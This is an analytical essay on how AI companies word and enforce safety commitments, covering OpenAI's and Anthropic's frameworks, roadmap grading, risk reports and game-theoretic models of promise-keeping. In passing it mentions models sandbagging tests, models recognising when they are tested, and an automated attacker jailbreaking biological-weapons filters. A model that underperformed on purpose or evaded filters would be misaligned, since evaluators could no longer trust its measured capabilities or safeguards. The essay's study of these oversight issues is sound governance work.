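Small changes in a verb can have the same effect. Suppose a rule says that outside experts "will" test every High model before release. Any release without a test is then a breach, whatever the reason. If the rule says they "should", the company owes an explanation for a release without a test, but a decent explanation fully excuses it. If it says the company will "strive to" have them test the model, outsiders would need the company's internal records to show that it hadn't tried. If it says the experts "may" test the model, the company hasn't committed to any testing.

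OpenAI generally uses "will" and "must" for its central duties, but a firm verb does little to bind a company that controls the conditions attached to it. OpenAI "will work with third-parties" to evaluate a model if it deems that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", so "will" here means roughly "may". The report on a model's safeguards "should include" evidence of how well they work and an assessment of the remaining risk, so a thin report would not clearly break the rule. OpenAI uses "will strive" for only one of its safety advisers' duties, which is to keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe risks.

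The present tense causes a different problem, because a reader could take it as a promise or as a description of how the company currently works. In the companion document, for example, a model whose risks are too high "is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds measures that sufficiently minimise them. A drafter can remove the doubt with one sentence at the start stating that every statement about what the company does or does not release is a commitment.

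### What counts as "sufficiently minimize", and who decides

Nearly everything in the High rule depends on the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published with version 2, advertised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. In an appendix, OpenAI explains that it can meet the standard by establishing that all plausible known routes to severe harm are "sufficiently addressed" by one or more claims. This definition relies on "sufficiently", the word it was supposed to explain. For misuse, the claims are that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted.

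The appendix also lists types of evidence, such as jailbreak bounty results and the time it takes to patch a known jailbreak, but it sets no thresholds for passing, and OpenAI calls the examples illustrative. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5% was enough, or whether 80% would have been. No single figure could settle that, because refusals are only one layer of protection. Under the framework, however, staff are already supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. Publishing those thresholds before testing began would let outsiders check much more and put little burden on the company.

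OpenAI also uses the phrase in its companion document, which covers risks including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold starts at thousands of casualties, so a model could pass under that framework and fail under the companion document.

An internal OpenAI body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends deploying the model, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members and chair and can approve or reject its recommendations. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", and can accept "any residual risks". Only the board of directors, which has a safety and security committee, can reverse leadership's decision.

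Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards are in practice sufficient if the chief executive is satisfied and the board does not object. The framework forbids deployment until the risk is sufficiently minimised, but the advisory group's finding is only a recommendation. If the group found the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive released the model anyway, it is unclear whether this would be a breach. Employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation. OpenAI promises to give the public its reasoning for the decision, but does not promise to disclose that its advisers disagreed.

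Google DeepMind's written procedure has been stricter. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a clause in which the company commits to having "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. The clause makes approval compulsory, whereas OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisers, but neither company gives an outsider a vote. The clause also does not restrict what the plan may contain, and it names three councils only as examples, so Google DeepMind could presumably send the plan to another body.

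OpenAI is vaguest about what follows a breach. It will investigate reported violations and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which could range from retraining an employee to withdrawing a model.

### Fixed tests or an argument for safety

A drafter can replace a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" with a fixed test, which sets a measure and a pass mark in advance. Alternatively, the framework can forbid release until the company has made a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them.

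Fixed tests are much easier for outsiders to check, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree about a score, but they go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Memorised answers might have triggered a rule tied to the original benchmark, and that rule could not have distinguished Astra from any stronger model that followed.

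A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding a test method that overcomes this or assuming a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. A fixed pass mark doesn't account for sandbagging unless the drafter adds an allowance for it.

A test adopted in good faith can turn out to measure the wrong thing. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model. In version 2 of its framework, it called this approach "flawed" and switched to assessing each safeguard separately. If it had made the old method a hard commitment, it would have had to keep using a bad test or break the commitment.

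A safety case avoids this because the company can use whatever evidence is best at the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, meaning that the systems do not pose unacceptable risk. But "safe enough" is hardly clearer than "sufficiently minimize", and a company that wants to release a model can nearly always produce an argument for releasing it. Unless someone independent can reject the argument, the company has only promised to write a document.

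Companies also may not yet be able to write good safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A full safety case therefore seems better suited to the optional goals for now, although a company could firmly commit to producing some of the contents.

Fixed tests that can block a release but not justify one are probably the most practical arrangement. If the model fails, the company may not release it, however good its argument. If the model passes, the company must still publish its argument for release and state what evidence would prove it wrong. OpenAI comes close to the last requirement in its companion document, where it promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. To keep the tests current, the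 company could reserve the right to replace them, but only before it starts testing a particular model. The drawback is that an outdated test will sometimes hold up a safe model, because the company cannot replace the test until the next model.

### How an exception can hollow out a rule

Even a precise rule will fail if its exception is broad enough. The best-known example from a professional code is probably standard 1.02 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code. Under the 2002 text, psychologists whose ethical duties conflicted with the law, regulations or another governing legal authority had to make known their commitment to the code and take steps to resolve the conflict. If that didn't work, they could follow the legal authority.

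The exception applied to every duty in the code, including the duty to avoid harm, and a psychologist could satisfy its conditions by objecting and then complying. It probably looked reasonable to anyone thinking about a court order to hand over a patient's records, but critics argued that it would also excuse psychologists who took part in abusive interrogations of prisoners held by the United States after September 2001. In 2010 the association deleted the permission to follow the legal authority and added that nobody may use the standard to justify or defend violating human rights. The new text is safer but gives less guidance, because it requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to resolve a minor conflict but no longer tells them what to do if those steps fail.

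A drafter can test an exception by imagining the worst thing someone acting in bad faith could do under it. If the rule was meant to prevent that, the exception is too wide. OpenAI's framework fails this test when it lets leadership accept "any residual risks", because it sets no upper limit on those risks. The framework's explicit exception is at least narrower. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

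The word "uniquely" in Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold acts as an unlabeled exception, which readers might miss because it is inside the trigger. The exemption also grows whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, which cannot happen with OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline.

### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI has a much tighter rule for its own staff. Its monitoring system, which covers training runs and tests that involve tools, alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". The rule specifies who decides and by when, and staff are expected to pause if they are still unsure. "Expected to" is weaker than "must", and outsiders cannot see the alerts, but a public commitment could include the same deadline,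 specified decision-makers and default to pausing.

Suppose a company starts with this clause:

> We will not deploy a model with dangerous biological capabilities until we have sufficiently minimised the risk.

Outsiders could disagree about what "deploy", "dangerous" and "sufficiently" mean, and about whose opinion counts. The table shows the clause rewritten in five stages, and the middle column, read from top to bottom, forms one rule. The numbers are illustrative.

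| Stage | New wording | Flexibility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound, and what they may not do | Neither the company nor any firm it controls or licenses will give anyone except its evaluators access to a new model or its weights, | The company cannot offer early access to trusted partners, such as vaccine researchers |
| Trigger and evidence | unless a named outside evaluator, using tests published in advance, has ruled out that the model can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, | Harmless models wait when results are unclear, and the company cannot explain away a bad result |
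| Standard for safeguards | or unless twenty outside specialists, given four weeks, have failed to make the protected model answer more than two of fifty sealed questions. | The company cannot substitute another protection that might work as well, and the test will age |
| Who decides | The evaluator publishes its verdict before any release, and neither the chief executive nor the board can override it. | A slow or mistaken evaluator can hold up a safe product |
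| Exceptions, breach and amendment | There are no exceptions. After a breach, the company withdraws access within 24 hours and publishes an account within two weeks. Changes take effect after 90 days and never apply to a model already in testing. | The company cannot release a useful model early in a pandemic, or quickly correct a mistake in the rule |

Two people who disagree about the danger of a model could now agree on whether the company had broken its rule. They would look up the evaluator's verdict and compare its date with the date customers first had access. They could still miss a secret release to a single customer. If the company had published the weights, withdrawing access would achieve nothing.

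The rewritten rule still depends on judgement. Someone at the evaluator now has to decide whether the tests rule out meaningful help to a novice, and outsiders only have to check what the evaluator concluded. This is a large improvement if the evaluator is competent and independent. But if the company can replace an evaluator whose verdicts it dislikes, the rule is worth little, even though it is very easy to check.

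A company that finds all five stages too expensive should probably relax the third. Its threshold of two questions in fifty will become outdated sooner than anything else in the rule, and it excludes protections nobody has thought of yet. The company could instead let the evaluator accept any safeguard it considers at least as strong, provided it publishes its reasons before the release. Outsiders might then dispute the evaluator's judgment, but they would still agree on whether it had approved the safeguard.

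## Writing optional goals that still change what a company does

A company can miss an optional goal without breaking its framework, so even a well-written goal may change nothing. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it bet that "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets would still work as a forcing function, making people do work they would otherwise put off.

An optional goal could change what a company does in two ways. A public target helps staff get time from other departments, as Karnofsky says it did for the ASL-3 filters. Customers, job applicants and journalists can also see when the company has missed its target and think less of it. Both effects depend on someone noticing the miss. Nobody can show that a company has missed a goal like "we aim to lead the industry in security", so it puts no pressure on anyone.

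Drafters can write optional goals so that misses are easier to notice. Each goal needs a deadline and a stated result; otherwise the company can always claim to be making progress. The company should grade itself publicly on a scale it chose in advance. Naming a person responsible for the goal gives directors someone to question, and gives that person a reason to complain early if the promised staff never arrive. After a miss, the company should explain what went wrong and what risk remains. Comparison with rivals shows whether the goal was ambitious, since a company can get perfect grades by promising only what its rivals have already done.

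Most of these supports can be hard commitments even though the goal is optional. For example, a company can commit to publishing a grade of its progress in February even if it doesn't know whether it can build a better monitoring system by January.

### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) centers on a three-column table. The columns list capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It uses the industry recommendations to guide its research and lobbying, but does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

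Anthropic's recommendations for developers can go much further than its own plans. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers make a strong argument that no insider could use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. These measures would help to catch a rogue insider, but they are much less demanding than what it recommends.

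Anthropic keeps its optional goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can update more often than the policy. The company must maintain the roadmap, show the full version to all full-time staff, publish a redacted version and report whether it has met the goals. It will also "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company could not achieve it.

The policy's table blurs the distinction between hard commitments and roadmap goals. For biological weapons, Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve" its present protections, which is a hard commitment. For automated research, it also uses "will" to say that it will complete its "moonshot" security projects, but these are roadmap goals, which the introduction says are not hard commitments. A footnote describes the whole column as a summary of "commitments". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's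 RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, count pursuing the relevant roadmap goals among the things Anthropic has committed to do unilaterally. If two specialists read the column that way, other readers probably will too. Writing "we aim to" beside each roadmap goal would make clear that it is not a hard commitment.

Anthropic has adopted only some of the supports described above. Its goals have deadlines, and it often states how confident it is of meeting them, which helps readers tell ambitious goals from easy ones. It must discuss any missed goals in its Risk Reports. The public roadmap names no owner for any goal, although the policy makes one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring the whole policy has enough resources. There is also no fixed scale for grading the goals.

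Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic does not have to delay a model while it catches up, and it judges the evidence and the cost itself.

### How the goals have been graded

By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had reported results for seven roadmap goals. The table draws on Anthropic's roadmap and its archive of former goals, *Previous goals*.

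| Goal | Deadline | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three moonshot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on retaining customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Substance "broadly achieved" |
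| Build a prototype for checking which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check systematically that training and behaviour follow Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic said it had met five of the seven goals and missed none. That is a good record, but several goals were easy. Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting both April goals when it set them, and they required it only to start some projects and write a report.

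The jailbreak goal is the most impressive. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it, and specified in advance that it would compare its internal findings with those of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to get past its filters. It built an automated attacker and tested it against three generations of filters, using the same eight questions that bounty hunters had worked on between April and September. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter generation, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. However, Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and it tested only biological weapons filters, although the original goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

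A grade can leave much unclear, as it did for the goal about Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had promised to run an oversight process over a representative sample of its training data and to test its arguments for the models' safety thoroughly, probably by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately misaligned. It did some of this testing, "though not as extensively" as it had intended. It also ran the oversight process, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Then it retired the whole goal while it considered what goals would work better for alignment.

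Stopping a useless check is sensible, but a weak check can also find nothing, and this one looked only for problems that Claude itself could detect. Outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing because there was nothing to find or because it was weak. "Partly missed" would have described the testing more clearly than "retired". The October roadmap still lists consistent measures for upholding the constitution among the things Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, which could be early 2027. However, it no longer sets a dated goal for those measures.

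The delay to the extreme security study is easier to defend. In May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months because it wanted the same people to work on a broader programme of security improvements. It announced the change in advance, gave the reason, and kept the old wording in its archive. Even so, the public deadline did not stop Anthropic from giving the project's staff other work. When Anthropic later reported the result, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

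None of this shows how much the roadmap changed what Anthropic did. Better jailbreak testing protects Anthropic's products, so the company might have built the system anyway. Anthropic declined to set a follow-up goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would advance the work well enough. To judge the roadmap's effect, outsiders would need to see a goal that clearly required the company to give something up and that staff had been neglecting before it was published.

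### Risk Reports and the quality of a disclosure

The roadmap covers what Anthropic hopes to do. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are now. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model, and any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must describe the evidence and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation.

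Outsiders can check whether the report contains all of this, but they can't hold Anthropic to a standard of quality, because it hasn't promised one. It "will" publish the reports, but it only "intends" them to be direct and candid. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers procedure, not substance. Mowshowitz complains that under this policy Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

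Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise to publish and still produce an argument that knowledgeable readers found inadequate.

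The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was more revealing. Its chapter on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims and lists ways they could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also had a Claude model review the draft with access to internal documents and messages. The model called the draft candid and largely faithful, but Anthropic also published its criticisms that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents.

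A company that only wanted to look good would probably not have published them, or revealed the lapse in the headline. This is decent evidence that regular reporting can bring out things a company would prefer to keep quiet. But a review by the company's own model took 24 minutes and is a poor substitute for independent scrutiny. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also found that the company several times effectively conceded his objections without changing its conclusions.

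A drafter can require contents that make a bad report easier to spot, even though "write a good report" can't itself be a hard commitment. Anthropic's list is a reasonable start, but it would be stronger if each report also had to include the evidence against its main conclusion and the result that would have changed the decision. For the roadmap, Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its goals. Anthropic has little excuse for refusing, because a company controls its budget much more fully than its research results.

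### Evidence from climate pledges and company reports

The Paris climate agreement relies on a similar idea. Countries choose their own targets, report on them and face review, without a penalty for falling short. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the approach in *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations* (2016). Volunteers played a game in which a group could avoid a shared loss if its members contributed enough of their own money. Members proposed a group target and announced individual pledges before deciding how much to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg compared groups that also had a review process with groups that did not.

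When people expected others to review their promises, this was more likely to affect their targets and pledges than their contributions. Where review raised average contributions, the effect was relatively small.

Companies differ from these players in ways that could make review more effective. They have employees who read the promises, and they need to keep their customers' trust for years. They also benefit from some of their goals, since better security protects their trade secrets. The experiment is therefore most relevant to goals that cost one company a lot and mainly benefit everyone else, such as delaying a profitable model to study it further. For those goals, a more ambitious roadmap should earn a company very little credit until there is evidence of extra work.

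Another comparison is British company law, under which listed companies have to follow a code of good governance or explain why they haven't. The code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chairman and chief executive. In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. They found that compliance rose, but that companies that departed from the code frequently gave standard, uninformative explanations.

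This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a duty to explain will be enough. Shareholders in these companies had money at stake and could vote against directors, yet many of the companies still got away with boilerplate explanations. Readers of an AI company's roadmap usually have less power than those shareholders and understand less about the company's work.

Good explanations can still be valuable. In a related working paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons outperformed the others, including those that fully complied. This does not show that departing from the code helped them, since well-run companies may write better explanations, but it suggests that readers shouldn't treat every departure as a failure. An AI company that drops a goal for a specific, well-argued reason may be doing better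 work than one that meets every easy target.

Explanations can also become a way of lowering the standard. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four times it had not met the full letter of its own policy, which it presented as binding at the time. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic was unusually open about this, and the lapses it described were small. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing or clarifying the policy. Each change may have been justified, but a reader who saw only the new policy would not know that the company had found the old one hard to keep. A drafter should therefore require the company to grade itself against the original wording before it revises a goal.

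### What happened to the lawyers' two tiers

The American Bar Association's Model Code of Professional Responsibility of 1969, which most American states adopted in some form, contained both mandatory rules and aspirational goals. Its disciplinary rules set the minimum below which a lawyer faced punishment, while its ethical considerations described what every lawyer should strive for. One ethical consideration urged every lawyer to find time to serve the disadvantaged, but a lawyer who never did so broke no disciplinary rule.

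The drafters weakened this separation in their own introduction by inviting disciplinary bodies to use the canons and ethical considerations as guidance in interpreting the mandatory rules. Some courts went further. Iowa's supreme court held in 1979 that breaking an ethical consideration could by itself justify discipline. Courts also disqualified lawyers from cases under the canon on avoiding "even the appearance of professional impropriety", a phrase so vague that lawyers could hardly know in advance what it prohibited.

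In 1983 the association replaced the code with its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, partly because the code's structure was confusing. The old code also concentrated on lawyers who argue cases in court and offered too little to those who advise companies or negotiate deals, and court decisions on fees and advertising had overtaken parts of it. The new text has binding rules followed by comments, and it states that the comments add no obligations. But since 1993, one rule has said that lawyers "should aspire" to at least fifty hours of free legal work a year, and its commentary says that disciplinary bodies are not meant to enforce this.

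The lawyers' experience is a reason to draft carefully more than a reason to avoid having two tiers. The code often covered the same subject in both tiers in different words, and it encouraged readers to use one tier to interpret the other. Anthropic's table has a similar fault where it uses "will" for both hard commitments and optional goals. If outsiders treat every missed goal as a broken commitment, the company's lawyers will probably make the goals vaguer or easier. Critics who want ambitious goals therefore also have a reason to keep the distinction and to use "breach" only for hard commitments.

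The opposite risk is that people do only the minimum. A busy lawyer has an obvious reason to learn only the rules whose violation could end a career, and an AI company's staff may do the same when a launch is close. Williams and Freund point to a change that makes this more likely at Anthropic. Under the old policy, the company started with demanding requirements for future safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker requirements and keeps them by default, adding stronger safeguards if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

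So far, Anthropic has sometimes done more than its minimum. It met the jailbreak goal almost three months early. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It did this months after giving up its general promise to pause. But the two-tier policy was less than a year old and public alarm about AI was unusually high, so these actions are weak evidence of what the company would do when the public is less alarmed.

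A framework can counter this risk by raising its minimum requirements as the company meets its goals. Anthropic currently removes completed goals from its roadmap. It says it will either keep its practice consistent with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes, so it could let a finished safeguard lapse as long as it disclosed this. A stricter framework would make keeping the safeguard a hard commitment, since the company would already have shown that it could do the work.

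A security goal with all these supports might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> By 1 July 2027, we aim to complete 45 of the 50 security improvements on a list that our outside auditor already holds. The head of security is responsible for this goal. By 15 July, we will publish the auditor's count. If it is below 45, we will explain what risk remains and whether we fell short because of difficulty, cost or a change of priorities. Missing the target does not breach this framework, but failing to publish the count does. We will not remove a completed improvement unless the auditor agrees that its replacement is at least as strong.

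Anthropic's version of this goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list, which could mean 60% or 95%. Specifying 45 of 50 makes the goal much easier to grade, but the company may be tempted to finish the 45 easiest improvements. Anthropic observes in its roadmap that security depends on the weakest link, so the remaining five could be the ones an attacker needs. The drafter should therefore require a separate grade for each of the few improvements that matter most. The last sentence of the clause, which makes every finished improvement permanent, also gives the company a reason to keep difficult or experimental ones off the list. The auditor should therefore also be able to say publicly that something important is missing from it.

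## Working out whether a company has reason to keep its promise

Clear wording lets outsiders see whether a company has kept a promise, but the company also needs a reason to keep it. Some reasons are moral, and some staff would refuse to break a safety promise whatever the consequences. It is still worth asking whether the company would keep the promise if it considered only its own gains and losses, because a promise that passes this test doesn't depend on who is in charge.

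### A single decision

A company that thinks this way keeps a promise if the chance of being caught breaking it, multiplied by what the company would lose if caught, is at least as large as what it would gain by breaking it.

Suppose a company has promised to run an outside test before every release, but could release a model three months early by skipping the test. The early release is worth $10 million. There is a 0.3 chance that outsiders will catch the breach, which would cost the company $20 million in cancelled contracts, departing staff and fines. The expected loss is 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million, so breaking the promise leaves the company $4 million better off on average. Keeping the promise would be more profitable if the chance of detection were above 0.5, the loss were above about $33 million, or the gain were below $6 million, with the other numbers unchanged.

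A breach counts as detected only if someone learns of it and the company can't argue that it kept its promise. If there is a 0.6 chance that a journalist learns about the early release, and a 0.5 chance that the company then fails to excuse it by disputing what "release" or "test" means, the chance of detection is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If a better-drafted clause raises the second probability to 0.9, the chance of detection rises to 0.54 and the expected loss to 10.8, which gives the company a reason to keep its promise even though the penalty hasn't changed.

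The chance of detection also varies a lot between promises. A forbidden training run is much harder to detect than a release. If the chance of catching such a run were only 0.05, the company's loss from being caught would have to reach 200 to offset a gain of 10.

Only the losses that the company itself would suffer from a breach add to its incentive to keep the promise. If a breach leads to a catastrophe, other people bear most of the harm, and the company can't lose more than everything it owns. Its incentive can therefore be weakest, relative to the harm, when the harm is worst. The people who decide may also lose less than the company does, for example if an executive collects a bonus for the launch and leaves before anyone discovers the breach.

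A company that writes its own framework can also escape a promise by amending the framework. If the criticism for openly deleting the promise would harm the company by 5 units, raising the penalty for breach from 20 to 200 only makes the company more likely to delete it. A reader therefore needs to apply the test twice, once to breaking the promise and once to amending it. A notice period reduces the incentive to amend. If changes take effect after 90 days, a company that amends its framework to gain a three-month lead will have lost that lead by the time the change applies.

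### Two rivals who deal with each other repeatedly

Rival companies watch each other for years, so breaking a promise can change how a rival acts later. The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two companies do better if both keep a safety promise than if both break it, but each does better by breaking it, whatever the other does.

The model uses three payoffs and a weight on the future. T, for temptation, is what a company earns in a round when it breaks the promise and its rival keeps it. R, for reward, is what each earns when both keep it. P, for punishment, is what each earns when both break it. The weight is how much a company values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If the weight is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. The weight is lower for a company that is impatient or expects the rivalry to end soon.

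Suppose each company keeps its promise until the other breaks it, and after that neither ever cooperates again. If the weight on the future is d, a company that always keeps its promise earns R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d). A company that breaks it earns T once and then P in every later round, for a total of T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

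The table uses R = 4 and P = 1. In the last column, the rival takes two rounds to notice the breach, so the company gets the temptation payoff twice.

| Temptation (T) | Weight needed if the rival notices after one round | Weight needed if the rival notices after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A company that once had reason to keep its promise can lose that reason as the temptation to break it grows. If a company's weight on the future is 0.5 and the temptation is 5, keeping the promise is worth 8 in total and breaking it is worth 6. If the temptation rises to 20, keeping the promise is still worth 8, but breaking it is worth 21. The company can therefore change its mind even if it is just as patient and just as worried about its rival's reaction as before.

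A bigger market alone would not have this effect, because the required weight stays the same if T, R and P all double. The danger is a prize that goes mainly to the first company to break the promise. AI could create such a prize if the first company to automate its own research pulled far ahead of the others. That prospect also lowers the weight a company gives to the future, because a company that expects to win outright has little to fear from a rival's retaliation.

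Cooperation can collapse before the prize arrives. If both companies know that the temptation to break the promise will be irresistible in 2029, neither can deter a breach in 2028 by threatening to stop cooperating in 2029, because cooperation will end then anyway. Both therefore have a reason to break the promise in 2028, which removes the reason to keep it in 2027, and so on back to the present. The effect is weaker when nobody knows the date, but each company still has to allow for the chance that the next round is the last one that matters.

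A promise to pause can also become more tempting to break the longer the pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint between countries, models a developer whose stock of computing hardware keeps growing while it holds back. In a closely related model that assumes computing power doubles every six months, a developer would have sixteen times as much after a two-year pause. If it then broke the pause, it could move much faster than it could have at the start.

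### When each would comply if the other did

Some promises are easier to sustain, because a company would really prefer to keep them as long as its rival does too. Two companies might both want to sell models with strong safeguards, since customers and governments would trust the whole industry more, but neither wants to be the only one paying for them. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The payoffs to one company could be:

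| | Rival complies | Rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company breaches** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival complies, the company does better by complying too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Its only reason to breach is the risk that the rival will breach, in which case complying gets it 0 and breaching gets it 2. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability p, it expects 4p from complying and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from breaching. Complying is at least as good when p is at least two thirds.

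*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a test for which of two strategies tends to spread when people copy whoever is doing well. The test adds each strategy's payoff against a rival who does the same to its payoff against a rival who does the opposite, and the strategy with the higher total tends to spread. Here complying scores 4 + 0 = 4 and breaching scores 3 + 2 = 5, so breaching tends to spread even though everyone would be better off complying.

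Having more rivals makes it harder for a company to justify keeping its promise. If a company benefits only when all four of its rivals comply, and it thinks each is 90% likely to do so, the chance that all four comply is about 66%, which is slightly too low to give the company reason to comply. One untrusted company can therefore lead the others to stop complying, even if they would all have preferred to comply.

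An alternative to larger penalties is for customers or governments to reward a company that complies alone. If the reward raised that company's payoff from 0 to 1, it would need to be only 50% confident that its rival would comply. If the payoff rose to 2, the company would comply whatever it believed. Evidence that the rival is complying also helps much more than it would in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a company that knows its rival will keep its promise still gains by breaking its own.

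So it matters a lot which game AI companies are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game. Karnofsky does not think today's race is a prisoner's dilemma. The game probably differs between promises in the same framework. Filters on weapons questions take little effort to maintain once a company has built them, and a company gains little from being the only one without them. A long pause in training gives rivals time to catch up, so a company would be much more tempted to break a promise to pause.

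### What formal models of AI races assume and find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models. Each team is randomly assigned an ability to build AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team chooses once, making the best choice it can given what the others choose.

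The results depend on the number of teams (n), how much teams hate to lose to each other (their enmity, e), and how much ability matters compared with cutting corners (m). Suppose no team knows its own ability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has made its own disaster more likely. The safety level that balances these effects is m/(en), with a maximum of 1.

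When m is 1 and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Their most surprising result is that, with two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows both teams' abilities. The leading team then knows how far ahead it is and takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little in a close race.

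This argument against transparency depends on teams choosing only once. They can't respond to a rival's recklessness, so they can use information only to calculate how much safety to give up. The argument also concerns information about ability. An auditor could confirm that a company has its promised safeguards without publishing how its unreleased models compare with anyone else's, and the argument is no reason to object to that.

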